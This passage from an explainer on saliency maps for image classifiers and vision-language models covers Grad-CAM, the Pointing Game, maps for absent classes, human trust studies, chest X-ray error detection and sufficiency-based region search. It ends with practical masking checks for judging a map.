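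Adding salience can turn such a miss into a hit. Suppose a network's basin features have an activation of 6 at the basin, and its tap features have an activation of 3 at the tap. The output unit for "sink" gives the basin features a weight of 0.3 and the tap features a weight of 1, so the basin adds 1.8 to the logit and the tap adds 3. The table shows each place's share of the map.

| Map | Basin | Tap | Pointing Game |
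|---|---|---|---|
| Class map for "sink" | 0.375 | 0.625 | Miss |
| Activations | 0.67 | 0.33 | Hit |
| Average of the two | 0.52 | 0.48 | Hit |
| Product, divided by its total | 0.55 | 0.45 | Hit |

Both ways of combining the maps move the peak to the basin, which improves localisation but makes the maps less faithful to the model. Removing the tap would lower the logit by 3 and removing the basin would lower it by only 1.8, so the combined maps reverse the class map's correct order.

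### Maps of classes that didn't win

A class map can look convincing even when the network gives that class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of the two animals fell below 10⁻¹⁶, but Grad-CAM's maps for them still marked the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness. The maps do help someone who wants to find the animals, but they don't explain why the network answered "airliner".

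The Grad-CAM paper also changed the Pointing Game to include absent objects. It made maps for the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and contrastive Excitation Backprop 60.3%. Part of the gap may come from normalisation, which removes the strength of the evidence from Excitation Backprop's maps and makes a threshold less useful. The test can also penalise a faithful map. If the network wrongly found strong evidence for an absent class, an accurate map of that evidence should be bright, which could keep the class from being rejected.

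The same problem affects models that match images with text. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including CLIP, which turns an image and a text into vectors and scores how closely they align. The text is the task prior. For each photograph, the researchers made one map for the object shown and one for a class not in the photograph, then compared both with the object's outline. With Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation on CLIP, the average overlap was 48.7% for the object shown and 44.9% for the absent class. With Grad-CAM, it was 44.7% and 33.8%.

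Bilgiç and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the text vectors. If A is the class in the picture, B is an absent class and θ is the angle between their vectors, then a map that is linear in the text vector satisfies

map for B = cos θ · (map for A) + remainder

The remainder comes from the part of B's vector that is perpendicular to A's. For the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the cosine averages 0.59, so a typical map for an absent class contains more than half of the map for the class that is present. The remainder can cancel some of this, which may partly explain why the similarity of two names only loosely predicted the strength of the false map (correlations of 0.18 to 0.35 for the five methods tested).

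Their remedy removes from the text vector the directions it shares with related concepts, much as CASE does with gradients. Averaged over nine combinations of model and method, overlap rose from 48.2% to 51.6% for classes in the picture and stayed at about 40% for absent classes. The gap widened almost entirely because the maps for classes in the picture improved.

### Can people name the class?

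Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people can tell which class a map explains. They chose PASCAL VOC photographs containing exactly two object categories and used VGG-16 and AlexNet to make maps for each category. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" They tested 90 image-class pairs, with four kinds of map for each pair, and collected nine answers per map.

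The workers were right 44.4% of the time with Guided Backprop alone and 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. Multiplying by Grad-CAM also raised accuracy for deconvolution, from 53.3% to 61.2%. Guessing between two objects would give 50%, so the Guided Backprop maps didn't help people identify the class, and accuracy with Guided Grad-CAM was only 11 points above chance.

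The study didn't test Grad-CAM alone, so we can't tell whether the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM helped people or got in their way. Selvaraju and colleagues did include Grad-CAM in a separate test of faithfulness. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared the changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backprop. Guided Grad-CAM was therefore barely more faithful than Grad-CAM alone, and all three correlations were low.

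Bilgiç and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind with 200 people. They made 1,500 maps from photographs with at least two objects, and for half of the maps they removed the shared directions from the text. Participants answered "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" and rated their confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the explanation. Accuracy, confidence and trust were all higher for the maps with the shared directions removed.

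In both studies, the correct answer was the class the researchers had chosen to explain, so the studies measured whether people could recover the task prior from the map, which is class sensitivity judged by eye. A map for "sink" that correctly marked the tap might have led people to the wrong answer. Participants didn't have to predict what the network would do with a new photograph, or notice when the network was wrong.

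### Trust and mistakes

Selvaraju and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a second study, where 54 workers compared the reliability of VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 is more accurate, but the workers saw only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They viewed one map from each network and gave a rating from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backprop.

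Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people recognise the better network. However, people already showed most of the preference for VGG-16 when they saw Guided Backprop maps, which hardly depend on the class. They may have been responding to how clear the pictures looked. The study compared only one pair of networks, so a general liking for VGG-16's maps would have produced the same result.

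More recent studies still rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience each rated 60 maps on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they made the student trust the classification. These ratings measure satisfaction, so a convincing map of a wrong decision could also score well. Williamson and colleagues cite HIVE, a 2021 study which found that visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong.

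The most direct recent test of whether maps reveal mistakes used no human readers. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one US hospital. They tested both models at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false positives, depending on the model and site.

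A map that highlights the corner of an X-ray instead of the chest looks like a warning sign. Chapagai and colleagues turned this idea into a number, which they call enrichment:

E = (share of the map inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. They compared enrichment with the model's margin, which is how far its output exceeds the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the chance that a correct finding scores higher than a false one, so a measure at 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector based on the model's confidence, which they had calibrated at the training hospital. All figures are for DenseNet-121 and Grad-CAM.

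| Site | Enrichment | Margin | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at the two US sites. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, but adding it made the detector worse. At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with false findings, so the detector had learned to treat enrichment as evidence that a finding was false. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from a different mix of diseases. For the transformer, enrichment stayed close to chance everywhere and added at most 0.005.

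These maps passed the randomisation test, and DenseNet's peaks fell inside the radiologists' outlines for 57.5% of the findings in a Stanford benchmark, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. However, because this DenseNet ends in pooling and one linear layer, the full class map only spreads the class score over the image, so it isn't an independent check on that score. A confident false positive, like a correct detection, comes from strong evidence that usually lies in the chest.

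Enrichment is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice things it misses, such as a highlight on the wrong part of a lung. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations didn't offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

Maps have a better record with faults that affect a whole class than with single mistakes. Grad-CAM, for example, showed that one classifier told doctors from nurses by their faces and hair. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test that adds a marker to the training images of one class, giving the network a shortcut to learn. On marked test images, the peak of a plain saliency map fell on the marker 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM's peak did so every time.

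On clean images, Grad-CAM's peak still fell on the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain saliency. This helps an engineer auditing the network, because it reveals the shortcut even when the marker is missing. But it could mislead someone who wants to know what in a particular clean photograph led to the answer, since there is no marker at that place.

### Evidence that is enough for the answer

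Sufficient evidence for a model's output consists of the parts of the image that would produce that output on their own. In their July 2026 paper on initialisation, Gu and colleagues point out that this is different from both local sensitivity, which gradients measure, and internal activation.

Suppose, for example, that a network's score for "cat" is the larger of two values, 4 from the left ear and 3 from the right. Gradient times activation gives the left ear 4 and the right ear 0, because a slight change to the right ear doesn't affect the score. But hiding the left ear lowers the score only to 3, because the right ear's value is still 3.

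Gu and colleagues measure sufficiency by running the network on part of the image. If f(S) is the probability of the chosen answer when only the regions in S are visible, then

sufficiency of S = f(S)

necessity of S = 1 − f(all regions except S)

A step-by-step search, which adds one region at a time, can miss regions that are useful only in combination. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, searches for a whole set of regions at once. It divides the image into 64 regions and then works as follows:

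1. Draw 32 random masks, each of which leaves a fixed number of regions visible (8 for classifiers and 10 for multimodal models).
2. Run the network on each masked image and record the probability of the chosen answer.
3. Keep the seven best masks and make the regions that appear in them more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best mask found.

The result is a small set of regions instead of a heat map. When a test requires a full ranking, the step-by-step search continues from this set. Gu and colleagues also tried a simpler starting point, CoPAIR, which merges neighbouring regions into groups and tests the groups individually and in pairs.

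On ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, starting the step-by-step search from TRACE raised its insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 for one version of CLIP and from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101. The deletion score for ResNet-101 got slightly worse, rising from 0.130 to 0.142, probably because TRACE selected its masks only for sufficiency. Regions can be enough for an answer without being necessary if the rest of the image contains the same evidence.

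Gu and colleagues also used single masks to correct wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each method corrected. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ were allowed every cut-off in their rankings, while TRACE and CoPAIR were allowed only one mask.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 69.6 | 68.3 |
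| IGOS++ | 72.6 | 70.3 |
| CoPAIR, one mask | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| TRACE, one mask | 94.4 | 96.0 |

A small part of the picture was usually enough for the model to answer correctly, but the results don't show what caused the wrong answer. The search also favours masks that make a chosen answer more likely, so the user has to know the correct answer beforehand. If that answer is "no", hiding most of the picture might produce it whichever regions stay visible. Random masks of the same size would be a useful comparison.

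### Checking a combined map

A reader with access to the network can check a combined map without a benchmark. One way is to keep the colour scale fixed and change the target class, first to the class with the second-highest score and then to one that isn't in the picture. If the map highlights the same region every time, that region reflects salience or evidence that the classes share.

Viewing each component separately shows what it contributes to the combined map. In the sink example, the class map peaks on the tap and the activation map peaks on the basin, so the combined map's peak on the basin comes from the activations. If the combined map looks almost the same as the activation map, the task prior has contributed little. The class map should keep its negative values for this comparison.

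The most informative check is to mask the highlighted region and run the network again. Masking any region often lowers the class score a little, so the drop should be compared with the drops from masking a random region of the same size and from masking the region that the activation map alone would pick. The reverse test masks everything except the highlighted region. If the network gives the same answer in both tests, the highlighted region is sufficient for that answer, but the rest of the image also contains evidence for it.

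Masking could also settle the cases of the sink and the father. If covering the tap lowers the score for "sink" more than covering the basin does, the map was right and should not have been counted as a miss in the Pointing Game. For "father", the test would compare covering the child with covering the man.
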